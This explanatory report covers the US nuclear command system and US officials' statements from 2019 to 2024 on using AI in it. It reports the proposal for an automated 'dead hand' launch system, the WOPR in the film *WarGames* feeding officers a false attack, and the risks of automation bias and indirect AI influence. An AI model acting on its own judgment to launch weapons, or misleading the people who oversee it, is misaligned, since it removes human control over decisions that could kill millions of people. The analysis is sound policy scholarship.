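# US military statements and plans on artificial intelligence in nuclear command

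## How US nuclear command works and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, command posts, radio links and procedures through which the United States would learn of a nuclear attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. Since 2019, senior US officers and officials have publicly discussed what artificial intelligence (AI) may do in this network. At first they expressed doubt about almost any such use. More recently they have described plans for AI to process data, draft options and protect networks, while people keep the decision to launch. How much they are promising depends on which steps the system has, how long each one lasts, who has to act and what software already runs there.

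### The parts of the system

The network is large, and much of it is old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts track missiles in flight. The data go to three main centers: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the operations center of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian warning organization in Colorado Springs. Two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, can take over if an attack destroys the centers on the ground. Hardened satellites and very-low-frequency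 radio carry orders to bombers, missile silos and submerged submarines.

The nuclear command system has to meet two competing demands. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists think tank, calls them positive control, meaning that the weapons always work when the President orders their use, and negative control, meaning that they never work without that order. New software can improve one and weaken the other. For example, a program that finds a clear radio path for an order strengthens positive control, but it would weaken negative control if an intruder could use it to insert a false order.

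### One warning, minute by minute

The government keeps the exact procedures secret, so the times given here are public estimates by outside analysts and former officers. Several come from Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who later became a scholar of nuclear command. The estimates are for an intercontinental ballistic missile fired from Russia, which would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructs the sequence in *All the King's Weapons*, partly from interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander.

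Satellites detect the launch almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the three centers. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. There is no official figure for how long this step takes. It takes about three minutes in Annie Jacobsen's 2024 book *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, as New Politics recounts it, but the book dramatizes the launch of a single North Korean missile and its timings are only illustrative.

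Radar confirmation comes roughly 10 minutes after launch. The warning system checks for agreement between two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar, which the Congressional Research Service calls "dual phenomenology". However, the President does not have to wait for radar confirmation and, under time pressure, might decide before it arrives.

Meanwhile, increasingly senior people join a conference call until, if necessary, someone connects the President, Kehler told Knight-Boyle. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge at the Pentagon center would probably bring the President in immediately. The STRATCOM commander would then brief the President on the strike options, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could add advice. Once the President wants to discuss those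 options, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference.

The strike options are listed in a "black book" inside the briefcase, or "football", that a military aide carries near the President at all times. The President can pick one, do nothing, or ask STRATCOM for a new option. Planners can design a small strike fairly quickly, with a hurried legal review, but in a crisis they would not have time to design one involving hundreds of weapons. To give an order, the President reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the President's identity but does not itself unlock anything.

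The Pentagon center turns the choice into an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle says this takes about one minute. Crews receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with those on a sealed card from a safe. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall either type after launch.

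Radar confirmation takes 10 minutes, the message one and the silo crews two, which would leave the President 17 of the 30 minutes. Published estimates are lower because briefing the President, confirming identity and getting the missiles clear before the warheads land also take time. Blair put the figure at 10 minutes at most in The Japan Times (2017). In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the President would have two or three minutes, at best, to weigh options. The gap between these estimates shows how uncertain they are, and a missile from a submarine near the US coast could halve the whole timeline.

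The deadline is also short only if the President wants to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A President who was willing to lose those missiles could wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive and bombers could take off early. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, found that other nuclear crises might leave hours or days to decide. Its remedies for time pressure included better warning sensors and better displays for the President, but also trained advisers, more survivable forces and non-nuclear strike options. Officials who promote AI often say that it would add decision time, but on this evidence it is one of several ways to do so.

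### Sole authority

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. The National Security Council put it in writing in 1948, and the Defense Department repeated it in a 2024 report to Congress. Neither Congress nor the military can veto the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

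Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. The President has not always had sole authority to order nuclear use. Knight-Boyle notes that from the 1960s until about 1992, the NORAD commander had advance permission to use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders.

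The President has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, but other people and systems help prepare that decision. In a crisis of this kind, nearly everything the President knew about the attack would come through NC3, and most of the available responses would come from a menu that other people had written beforehand. Software could influence both the information and the menu without having authority to launch.

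### Rules, learning and language models

Automation has been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defense network used large computers to process radar data. Most of it is *rules-based automation*, in which software follows instructions that people wrote, such as reporting a launch when a reading meets certain conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives the example of missile warning software that identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the result to human operators for validation. Rules-based software always produces the same output from the same input, and engineers can trace why.

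*Machine learning* software derives its behavior from data. Mishra and Reiner classify a NORAD tool called Pathfinder as machine learning. It merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Operators had previously worked with data in separate systems and could miss what only the combined data showed. But a learned system can behave in ways its designers did not expect, particularly when conditions differ from those in its training data. Missile tests supply many examples of rocket plumes, but there is no record of a large nuclear attack for a program to learn from.

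*Large language models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) found it unclear from public reporting whether NC3 included any generative AI, the category that includes language models. It suggested that such a model might write realistic training scenarios or, much more consequentially, recommend military action.

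People use "AI" for all of these, which causes a lot of confusion. An official who says that AI has been in nuclear command for decades is right about rules-based software, but that is not evidence for or against including a language model in the President's conference.

Analysts have proposed uses for AI at almost every step of the sequence. The table lists the main ones, drawn from Hays and the Federation of American Scientists, alongside the public time estimates.

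| Step | Public time estimate | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost at once | Telling missile launches from debris or reflected sunlight |
| Assessment | A few minutes; radar confirmation about 10 minutes after launch | Merging sensor data, flagging anomalies |
| Conference and choice | Under 10 minutes, perhaps only 2 or 3 | Modeling an adversary's reactions, suggesting options |
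| Emergency action message | About 1 minute | Routing around jammed links, verifying signals |
| Action by crews | About 2 minutes for silos, 15 for submarines | Predicting equipment faults, long before any crisis |

The risks differ by task. The Federation of American Scientists organized a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists in February 2025. Participants saw little danger in maintenance and more in planning, targeting and decision support, where reliable data are scarce and people have less chance to check the output. Hays ranks the tasks similarly and adds that software for rerouting communications could accidentally leave a key decision-maker off the call, shifting authority in practice without any change in the rules.

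### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a "loop". The clearest way to distinguish versions of this control is to ask what happens at a given step if the person does nothing. Suppose software has concluded that missiles are on their way, and the next step is to send this warning to the conference of senior officers.

- **Human in the loop:** the warning stays where it is until an operator approves it. If the operator does nothing, it goes no further.
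- **Human on the loop:** the software sends the warning unless the operator stops it. If the operator does nothing, it goes up.
- **Human out of the loop:** the software sends the warning and the operator has no means of stopping it. Doing nothing and objecting have the same result.

These labels apply to individual steps, not to a whole system. A human could be in the loop for the launch order but on the loop for the warning that prompted it. The 2022 pledge on human control covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, so its scope depends on which steps count as critical.

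A person can also be in the loop without being able to veto a launch. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused. An operator also counts as being in the loop however carefully they check a warning, whether they approve it after two seconds or spend five minutes on it.

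### Who speaks for what

STRATCOM has the strongest claim to speak for the whole system. It is the military command responsible for nuclear operations, and in 2018 Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis made it the single operational commander for NC3. Its NC3 Enterprise Center oversees operations and shapes the next generation of systems. A STRATCOM commander's statement to Congress that the command will use AI is good evidence of what the command intends, but weaker evidence of what the government will build, since Hays finds that responsibility for modernization remains divided among several other organizations.

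Air Force Global Strike Command, created in 2009 after serious failures in handling nuclear weapons, operates the bombers, the land-based missiles and most NC3 systems. Its officers speak as the people who would have to run and maintain any new tool. The Pentagon's central AI office was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from 2018 to 2022 and is now part of the Chief Digital and AI Office. It promotes AI across the department, and its directors can speak with authority about the technology, but it is outside the nuclear chain of command.

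Civilians set US nuclear policy. The President issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are for, the Secretary of Defense turns it into more detailed direction, and military planners work from that. Civilian officials also oversee the Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of nuclear policy whose 2022 edition contains the human-control pledge. A general can explain such a pledge, or describe plans that raise questions about what it allows, but cannot change it. Congress can set limits by law and decides which systems to fund.

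## The case for keeping AI out, 2019–2021

Much of the 2019 debate about AI in US nuclear command was a reaction to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), published that August on the defense commentary site War on the Rocks. The article suggested that the United States might need an automated, AI-based system to respond to a nuclear attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin wrote in their own names, but both had professional ties to the nuclear forces. Lowther taught NC3 courses for the Air Force from a post at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and McGiffin, a retired colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

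### Deciding before the attack

Lowther and McGiffin start from the premise that deterrence requires an adversary to believe the United States could detect even a surprise attack, choose a response and send orders to its forces. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to arrive, which left plenty of time for these steps. Missiles cut the time to half an hour or less.

Newer Russian and Chinese weapons could cut the time to respond again. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer whom Lowther and McGiffin quote. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which ride up on a ballistic missile and then maneuver through the atmosphere, can hide their target until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. Lowther and McGiffin saw the stealthy missiles as the more immediate danger, because Russia already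 had them and could use them first against NC3.

Before turning to AI, they considered three other options. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles by road and rail, but it would still have to absorb the strike, with many American deaths and possibly the loss of its leaders. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to, a policy they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to respond as the United States and therefore a reason to negotiate. That plan fails if one of them refuses to take part.

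Under the fourth option, the President would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. In a crisis, software would detect the attack, pick the response the President had approved for it and direct the forces to carry it out.

The title refers to a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which was less automatic than its reputation suggests. According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and for the loss of the military leadership. Three officers in a deep bunker would then launch small rockets to send the firing order to the remaining missiles. The American system would go further by choosing a response based on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, without having to wait for an explosion.

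The proposal is most persuasive for an attack aimed at the President. If cruise missiles reached Washington before anyone could set up the conference call, there might be no presidential decision for a human-control rule to protect. The choice would then be between following an instruction given earlier and waiting for a successor to take over. Prewritten strike options and the NORAD commander's former permission to use some nuclear weapons are American precedents for advance instructions.

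But an advance decision settles only how to respond. Under this plan, software would still have to judge, within minutes, whether the specified attack was really happening. For example, a President might have approved a particular strike in reply to any attack by more than 50 missiles, but would have no say in judging whether the missiles on the screen were real.

Lowther and McGiffin conceded part of this. They noted that a program can learn the board game Go from an enormous number of practice games but has no such practice for nuclear war. They thought AI was best suited to helping people detect an attack and find the planned option that fitted it, which would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They wrote that whether the United States chose AI or another remedy was "not our primary concern", since their main complaint was that existing plans ignored shrinking decision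 time. The article therefore describes both an automated launch system and a much milder decision aid, and its critics mostly responded to the first. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

### Whether the deadline had really shrunk

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued that Russia's new weapons changed little. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so the US president would have more time to act, though less idea of where the warhead would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could threaten ports, but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington, but they could have done so during the Cold War. O'Brien thought Russia had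 built these weapons to get past US missile defenses, and President Vladimir Putin had said as much in public.

The point about cruise missiles is the weakest of these. It shows that the danger to Washington is old, but an old danger can still be serious. O'Brien answered that cheaper and better understood remedies existed. The United States could build more mobile command posts and backup links, or make Air Force One able to refuel in flight again, giving the President extra hours in a fairly safe place. It could also send submarines to sea with a sealed letter of instructions, as Britain does. The letter is also a decision made in advance, but it does not depend on software to recognize an attack.

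Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that the United States would probably never build an AI-based system of this kind, because it was confident that enough of its forces would survive to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after a first one has landed. They disagree partly about whether the aim is to guarantee retaliation, for which a few minutes matter little, or to let the President act before the warheads arrive, in which case every minute matters and so does the risk of acting on a false alarm.

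Admiral Charles Richard, who took command of STRATCOM in November 2019, took a position between the two. In a public conversation in May 2021, he said that "no president ever has to make a time-urgent decision", according to the Brookings Institution transcript, *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization* (2021). He added that he was not allowed to write a plan that required one, although the ability to decide quickly did help to deter an enemy. Four months earlier, in a session with the Defense Writers Group (2021), a forum for journalists who cover the military, he had been more concerned about warning. Asked about hypersonic weapons, he said that several nuclear command practices assumed a certain amount of warning, and that the United States would have to ensure it still got that warning or change its posture. Richard shared some of the worry behind the dead-hand article,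 but he did not propose automation as a solution.

### Whether software could judge an attack

Even with a shorter deadline, an automated system would be useful only if it could recognize an attack reliably. Horowitz told Field that developers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated data because they would have no real attack to learn from.

O'Brien added that an enemy would tamper with the real data. It could feed misleading signals to American sensors before a crisis, and might attack the satellites and communication links the software relied on once fighting began. The position of every stone on a Go board is certain, but in a war a missing data feed might mean a broken sensor, a jammed link or a destroyed radar station, and the software would have to keep working without confirmation of which it was. O'Brien admitted that people would struggle with this too, but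 saw no sign that a computer would do better.

A human check helps only if the person evaluates the machine's output. Horowitz's other concern was automation bias, the tendency to accept that output too readily. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterward told the experimenters about supporting evidence that had never existed.

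The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a satellite warning of five incoming missiles was false. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that no person would hold the post. The first fear applies as much to software that only advises as to software that launches, because a frightened officer with only a few minutes still has to decide whether to believe the advice.

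AI advice could also slow a launch decision. In April, before the dead-hand article appeared, Sankaran (2019) suggested in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that an algorithm could look for evidence that an alert was false. Developers would train it on past false alarms and warning failures. An officer who doubted a satellite warning, as Petrov did, would then have more than a gut feeling to go on. However, the public record of serious false alarms is short, and a program that dismissed a real attack would be dangerous.

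O'Brien also wanted AI to be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself", and gave an example from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 US intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, and in the meantime American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that matched the photographs could have warned them that nuclear warheads were probably already there.

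### The JAIC director's "pause"

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), discussed AI in nuclear command and control at Georgetown University's Kalaris Intelligence Conference in September 2019. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* reports that he said he wanted AI throughout the Defense Department as much as anyone, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". He had read the dead-hand article, and his immediate answer to its title was "No. We do not."

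His two reasons were that nuclear command and control was "the ultimate human decision" and that the technology was still immature, so the military needed plenty of time to test it. The first reason concerns the decision to launch and would hold no matter how good the software became. The second could apply to almost any task in NC3, including sorting sensor data, but only until tests showed that the software was reliable.

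Shanahan's quoted remarks were narrower than the headline, which suggests that he ruled out AI altogether. He gave a flat "no" to a proposal for automated response. About the rest of nuclear command he said only that he paused, and in the quoted remarks he did not name any supporting use, such as maintenance or data processing, that he would forbid. The article's statement that nuclear launch control is the last thing he would integrate AI with is in the reporter's words.

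Shanahan did not oppose military AI. In the same talk he said the United States would use AI in its weapons systems, and he disliked the term "arms control" for AI. The JAIC had started with fairly safe projects, such as predicting helicopter engine failures and mapping natural disasters, and planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the next year. Under that approach, nuclear command would come late, if at all. The JAIC had no part in modernizing NC3, so his caution did not bind the people doing that work. He returned to the subject in a 2025 article.

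### What the STRATCOM commanders said

General John Hyten, who commanded STRATCOM before Richard, sounded more open to AI than Shanahan did. His fullest comment on it is in the Breaking Defense interview *STRATCOM's Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*. The interview predates 2019 and the dead-hand debate, but Hyten had just sent the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs the operational requirements for the next generation of NC3.

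He said AI "can play an important part". He added that anything to do with nuclear weapons needed people "at critical points", because "there can be no mistakes and somebody has to check". He concluded that "there have to be humans in the loop".

Hyten's rule was stricter than the standard the Pentagon was adopting elsewhere. By September 2019, according to the Breaking Defense report on Shanahan's talk, the Pentagon's standard phrase for AI and weapons had become "human *on* the loop", partly because cyber defense moves too fast to wait for permission. Hyten also seems to have meant his rule to cover more than the launch order. He said in the interview that his first question on receiving a missile alert was whether it was valid, and that this was why people worked at the radars and the missile operations centers. By that reasoning, a program that passed a warning to the President's conference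 without an operator's approval would break his rule, even if the President still made the final decision.

Richard's statements are harder to use, because he did not discuss AI in the main public documents from his first years in command. Before his confirmation hearing in October 2019, he answered a long list of written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for VADM Charles Richard, U.S. Navy*. In response to several questions about NC3, he wrote that modernizing it had to remain a top priority and that the NC3 Enterprise Center was competing with private companies for skilled staff. Neither the questions nor the answers mention AI, even where the committee asked for his innovative ideas.

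In January 2021 he and Rear Admiral Ronald Fritzmeier, who then directed the Enterprise Center, explained their plans to the Defense Writers Group. The first stage of the new system would improve its satellites, harden it against cyberattack and code-breaking, and begin to let the military "dynamically reconfigure" the network. AI might help with reconfiguring the network, but ordinary software might also do it, and neither officer said which they planned to use.

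AI did not come up in Richard's conversation at the Brookings Institution that May either. Parts of NC3 predate the internet, and he compared updating them to fitting an engine computer to a 1973 Chevelle, where there was "just nothing to hook it to". He was talking about cybersecurity, but adding machine learning to the same equipment would present the same difficulty.

Richard could evidently make the public case for a new NC3 system without mentioning AI. This is weak evidence of what he thought about AI, since he may have had more urgent things to discuss. The command he took over was already interested in AI. Reiner and Wehsener (2019) point out in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that an earlier director of the Enterprise Center had publicly called for more AI and machine-learning engineers to work on the new system.

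### The argument for limited uses

In November 2019, Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener of the think tank Technology for Global Security published their reply to the dead-hand article. Reiner had worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff. Reiner and Wehsener opposed any system that could launch nuclear weapons without people, but they also considered "just don't" an inadequate answer, because AI was already part of NC3 "to varying degrees". They thought the useful questions were where to use it, how much to use and at what risk.

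In their claim about existing AI, they use the term broadly enough to include the automated warning systems of the Cold War. But they wanted to explore deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

Reiner and Wehsener tried to estimate how much of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network deep learning might affect. Published counts of the network's systems ranged from 107 to 240. The two identified about 99 from open sources and, after interviews with AI and NC3 specialists, judged about 39 percent of these to be plausible candidates for deep learning. They applied that share to the whole network and arrived at more than 93 systems.

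That total of about 94 is 39 percent of 240, the highest count of systems. It would be about 80 using the 204 systems Richard later gave, and about 42 using the lowest count. The calculation also assumes that the systems they could not identify resemble the ones they could, which is doubtful when so much of the network is secret. "Plausible" meant only that the technology might fit, and none of the designers they spoke to had said they intended to use it.

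The candidates included radio receivers, submarine radio rooms and satellite communications, where deep learning might help process signals. More generally, Reiner and Wehsener thought it could catch false alarms and missed detections, flag unusual activity and improve decision aids.

They worried most about how errors might build up when many such systems passed information to one another. For example (the calculation is not theirs), a chain of ten programs that each make a mistake once in every hundred cases will fail almost one time in ten, if the mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the result.

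They also asked what deep learning would do to "dual phenomenology", the cross-check between satellites and radar. If similar software interpreted data from both, one flaw could produce the same error in each, and the two sources would appear to confirm each other.

Reiner and Wehsener read the dead-hand article as a sign of an intense debate inside the government. That was partly a guess, since the article expressed only personal views. They also quoted Hyten's remark that AI could play an important part as evidence, but left out his insistence on keeping humans in the loop.

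### The 2021 commission

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on keeping the US lead in AI. The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Their first recommendation for reducing the risks of AI-enabled weapons was that the government "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy" that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They also wanted it to seek similar commitments from Russia and China, HSToday reported.

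The word "existing" shows that the commissioners did not think they were proposing a new restriction. They wanted the government to state its policy openly, partly so that it could ask other countries to do the same. They also strongly supported military AI. They urged the Defense Department to lay the foundations for using it widely by 2025, and they opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* quotes their argument that such a treaty would mainly pressure countries that obey international law.

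The recommendation covers only the authorization of nuclear use and does not limit software that shapes the President's information or options. The pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used broader wording.

### Launch, advice or any use at all

The table sorts these positions by what each would have barred AI from doing. It omits Richard because the documents above contain no statement by him about AI.

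| Who | Software decides to launch | AI advises on warnings or options | Other uses in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowther and McGiffin | Proposed, within limits set by the President | Favored | Favored |
| Shanahan | Rejected | Hesitated | Hesitated |
| Hyten | Ruled out by requiring humans in the loop | Open to it, with people checking at critical points | Open to it |
| O'Brien | Rejected | Favored as a decision aid | Favored for sorting intelligence |
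| Reiner and Wehsener | Rejected | Worth exploring, with careful testing | Worth exploring, especially in communications |
| NSCAI | Rejected | Outside the recommendation | Outside the recommendation |

None of them argued for keeping AI out of nuclear command entirely and permanently. Shanahan came closest, but much of his hesitation was due to the immaturity of the technology in 2019, a reason that would weaken as AI improved. The rejection of automated launch had a firmer basis, because Shanahan and O'Brien both held that people should make the decision however capable the software became. Officials had no settled position on using AI for advice. Hyten's demand that somebody check came closest to one, but he did not say how much time or independent information that person would need.

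## General Cotton's case: AI informs, humans decide, 2022–2025

General Anthony Cotton took over STRATCOM from Richard in December 2022 and made a much fuller public case for AI than Richard or Hyten had. He wanted AI to sort information and speed up staff work, while people made every decision about using nuclear weapons. In 2019, Shanahan had hesitated to use AI in nuclear command, partly because the technology was immature. Cotton treated its faults as something to research while his command developed tools.

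Cotton had used the NC3 network before he led STRATCOM. His first Air Force assignment was on a missile crew at Minot, North Dakota. Just before STRATCOM, he ran Air Force Global Strike Command, which by his count was responsible for about 68 percent of NC3.

### Written answers to the Senate, 2022

Before his confirmation, Cotton answered 125 written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Eleven of the questions in *Advance Policy Questions for General Anthony J. Cotton, U.S. Air Force* concern NC3, but none of the 125 questions or his answers mentions AI. As with Richard in 2019, the omission is weak evidence of his views on AI. Two of his answers are relevant to what he said later.

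The committee asked Cotton what future he saw for "non-traditional" sensors in the missile warning system. He replied that using "all available real-time data" would give a more accurate picture of a threat and help commanders recommend a proportionate response. He later made much the same argument for AI, though he then talked mostly about planning rather than warning.

He also rated the nuclear deterrent's protection against cyberattack as high, partly because many of its systems are isolated from one another. Two years later he was asking for data to flow freely between military systems, because AI needed it. He also wanted the flow to be secure, but every new connection reduces the isolation he had counted as a strength.

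### August 2024: no WOPR in Omaha

On August 13, 2024, during STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference, Cotton told reporters that AI and machine learning could help people analyze large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data, according to The Washington Times (2024). He said command systems supplied "incredible data", which AI could put in a form that military and civilian leaders could use.

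Cotton used the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer called the WOPR nearly starts a nuclear war, to explain what AI must not do. He said that anyone could come to STRATCOM and that "you will not see a WOPR there". He hoped that China and Russia also saw the danger of letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, or even conventional ones, without humans in the loop. His loosely stated reason was a lack of understanding of how the machine's decision would play out in a conflict.

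The newspaper's opening sentence calls this a prohibition, but Cotton cited no rule in the remarks it quotes. He described what his headquarters contained and what he thought wise.

The film also fits his argument less well than he suggested. For much of the story, the WOPR displays a simulated Soviet attack on the warning center's screens, and officers who believe the attack is real prepare to retaliate. The WOPR tries to fire the missiles itself only near the end. A rule against machine decisions would address the ending but not the earlier problem, in which humans are already in the loop and are acting on false information from the machine.

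### October 2024: the speech to the network builders

Cotton made his fullest case on October 28, 2024, in Omaha, at a Defense Department conference on intelligence information systems. The audience built and ran military networks. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) wanted more from them than AI, including better cybersecurity, shared data and recruits.

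He said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" so that leaders could respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". AI would process large amounts of data and help people make better-informed decisions sooner. "But we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", he said, and there must always be "a human decision in the loop".

Much of the speech was about data that STRATCOM had but could not use. Its sources came in different formats, and staff still entered information by hand, which Cotton called "hand-jamming". New software waited a long time for security approval to run on military networks. Offices that owned data guarded it, so senior leaders might have to decide with incomplete or contradictory information. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024), a report from the same day,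 highlighted his admission that the command still had "a long way to go".

Most of those problems would exist without AI. A common format would also help a planner using a spreadsheet, and a quicker approval process would help any new program. But the problems do limit what AI can do. Software cannot compare a bomber wing's readiness with the latest intelligence on a target if it can read only one of the two.

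Cotton also linked AI to the age of the NC3 network. STRATCOM was moving old systems onto modern equipment, hardening that equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and investing in secure cloud computing for its most important applications. The decision support tools came last on this list. Most machine learning requires modern equipment, so replacing the old systems is an opportunity to add AI, but it does not show that the new systems need it.

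His most unusual claim was that AI would itself help to deter attacks. He said that AI and machine learning "offer unique deterrence effects that complement traditional military power". His reasons were that better analysis would give American leaders a "decision advantage", conventional and nuclear forces would work together more closely, and coordination with allies would become easier. More generally, he argued, superior information technology would make an adversary's calculations less certain.

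This is plausible up to a point, since a government that hoped to paralyze American decision-making with a sudden attack might give up the idea if it thought the United States could still assess the attack and respond. But Cotton had said earlier in the speech that deterrence works because adversaries *know* the United States can always communicate with its forces. Both can be true if an enemy is sure the United States would respond but unsure whether it could defeat that response. Cotton did not say why uncertainty about American software would make a rival more cautious rather than more nervous, and he gave no example of AI having deterred anyone.

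Cotton also called for research into three risks: "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". The first resembles a worry Reiner and Wehsener raised in 2019, that errors could pass from one program to another. Indirect integration is harder to police. For example, an intelligence agency might use a language model to summarize reports on Russian troop movements for purposes unrelated to nuclear weapons, and one of those summaries might reach a STRATCOM planner during a crisis. AI would then have influenced a nuclear decision even though nobody had installed it in NC3. Having a human make the final choice would not prevent this, and Cotton's call for research suggests he knew that.

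### How the press read the speech

The defense press treated the speech mainly as news about modernization. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reported Cotton's enthusiasm for AI and his call for research on its risks. It also reported him as saying that AI could give leaders more "decision space". That phrase is not in STRATCOM's transcript of the speech, where he speaks of "decision advantage". The difference matters because an advantage over an enemy could come from deciding faster, without giving the President more time to think.

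Breaking Defense and Air & Space Forces Magazine also joined two sentences that are separate in STRATCOM's transcript. In the transcript, Cotton says that there must always be a human decision in the loop. His next sentence begins "To maximize the adoption of these capabilities" and goes on to say that STRATCOM must become a data-centric organization. Both publications attached the quoted words to the human in the loop, which made it sound as though he wanted humans there in order to get more AI adopted. The transcript is not conclusive, because a listener has to infer where a spoken sentence ends, but its version makes better sense. Shared data would plainly help the military adopt AI, whereas requiring a human decision would, if anything, slow adoption.

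The sharpest criticism came from the technology news site 404 Media. *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* accused Cotton of using "vague buzzwords and marketing hype" and argued that the secrecy of nuclear command and the vagueness of the term "AI" made it hard to know what he was proposing.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, an expert on nuclear secrecy, told the site that Cotton was clearly talking about systems that analyze information, not ones that launch missiles. He suggested replacing "AI" in the speech with "computer analysis", which made much of it sound ordinary. He thought an algorithm that searched satellite data for missile launches would surprise nobody, and that one based on machine learning was not necessarily scarier than one based on another method.

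He worried that people might not recognize its mistakes. In past false alarms, such as the one in 1960 when a radar reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack, people knew the equipment was fallible even before they knew what had gone wrong. Afterward they could usually find the cause, and they interpreted later readings with it in mind. Wellerstein thought this might also be possible with machine learning, since people can describe its typical errors without fully understanding them. But he thought it would require rigorous testing, and operators and decision-makers who knew those errors well.

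Three weeks later Cotton complained about the reaction to his speech. He recalled reading something to the effect that he "just wants AI to make the decision", and said "that's absolutely not what I said". He was right, but he did not name what he had read, and none of these three articles accused him of it. 404 Media wrote that he was clear a human would make the decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) mentions pushback on social media, which may be what he had in mind. His denial addressed the crudest version of the criticism but not how anyone would catch the software's errors.

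### November 2024: minutes instead of hours

He made the complaint on November 19, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a few days after the US and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A young nuclear scholar from the center asked how he would balance AI with human decision-making. The transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), is the best guide to what Cotton wanted from the technology because he gave examples.

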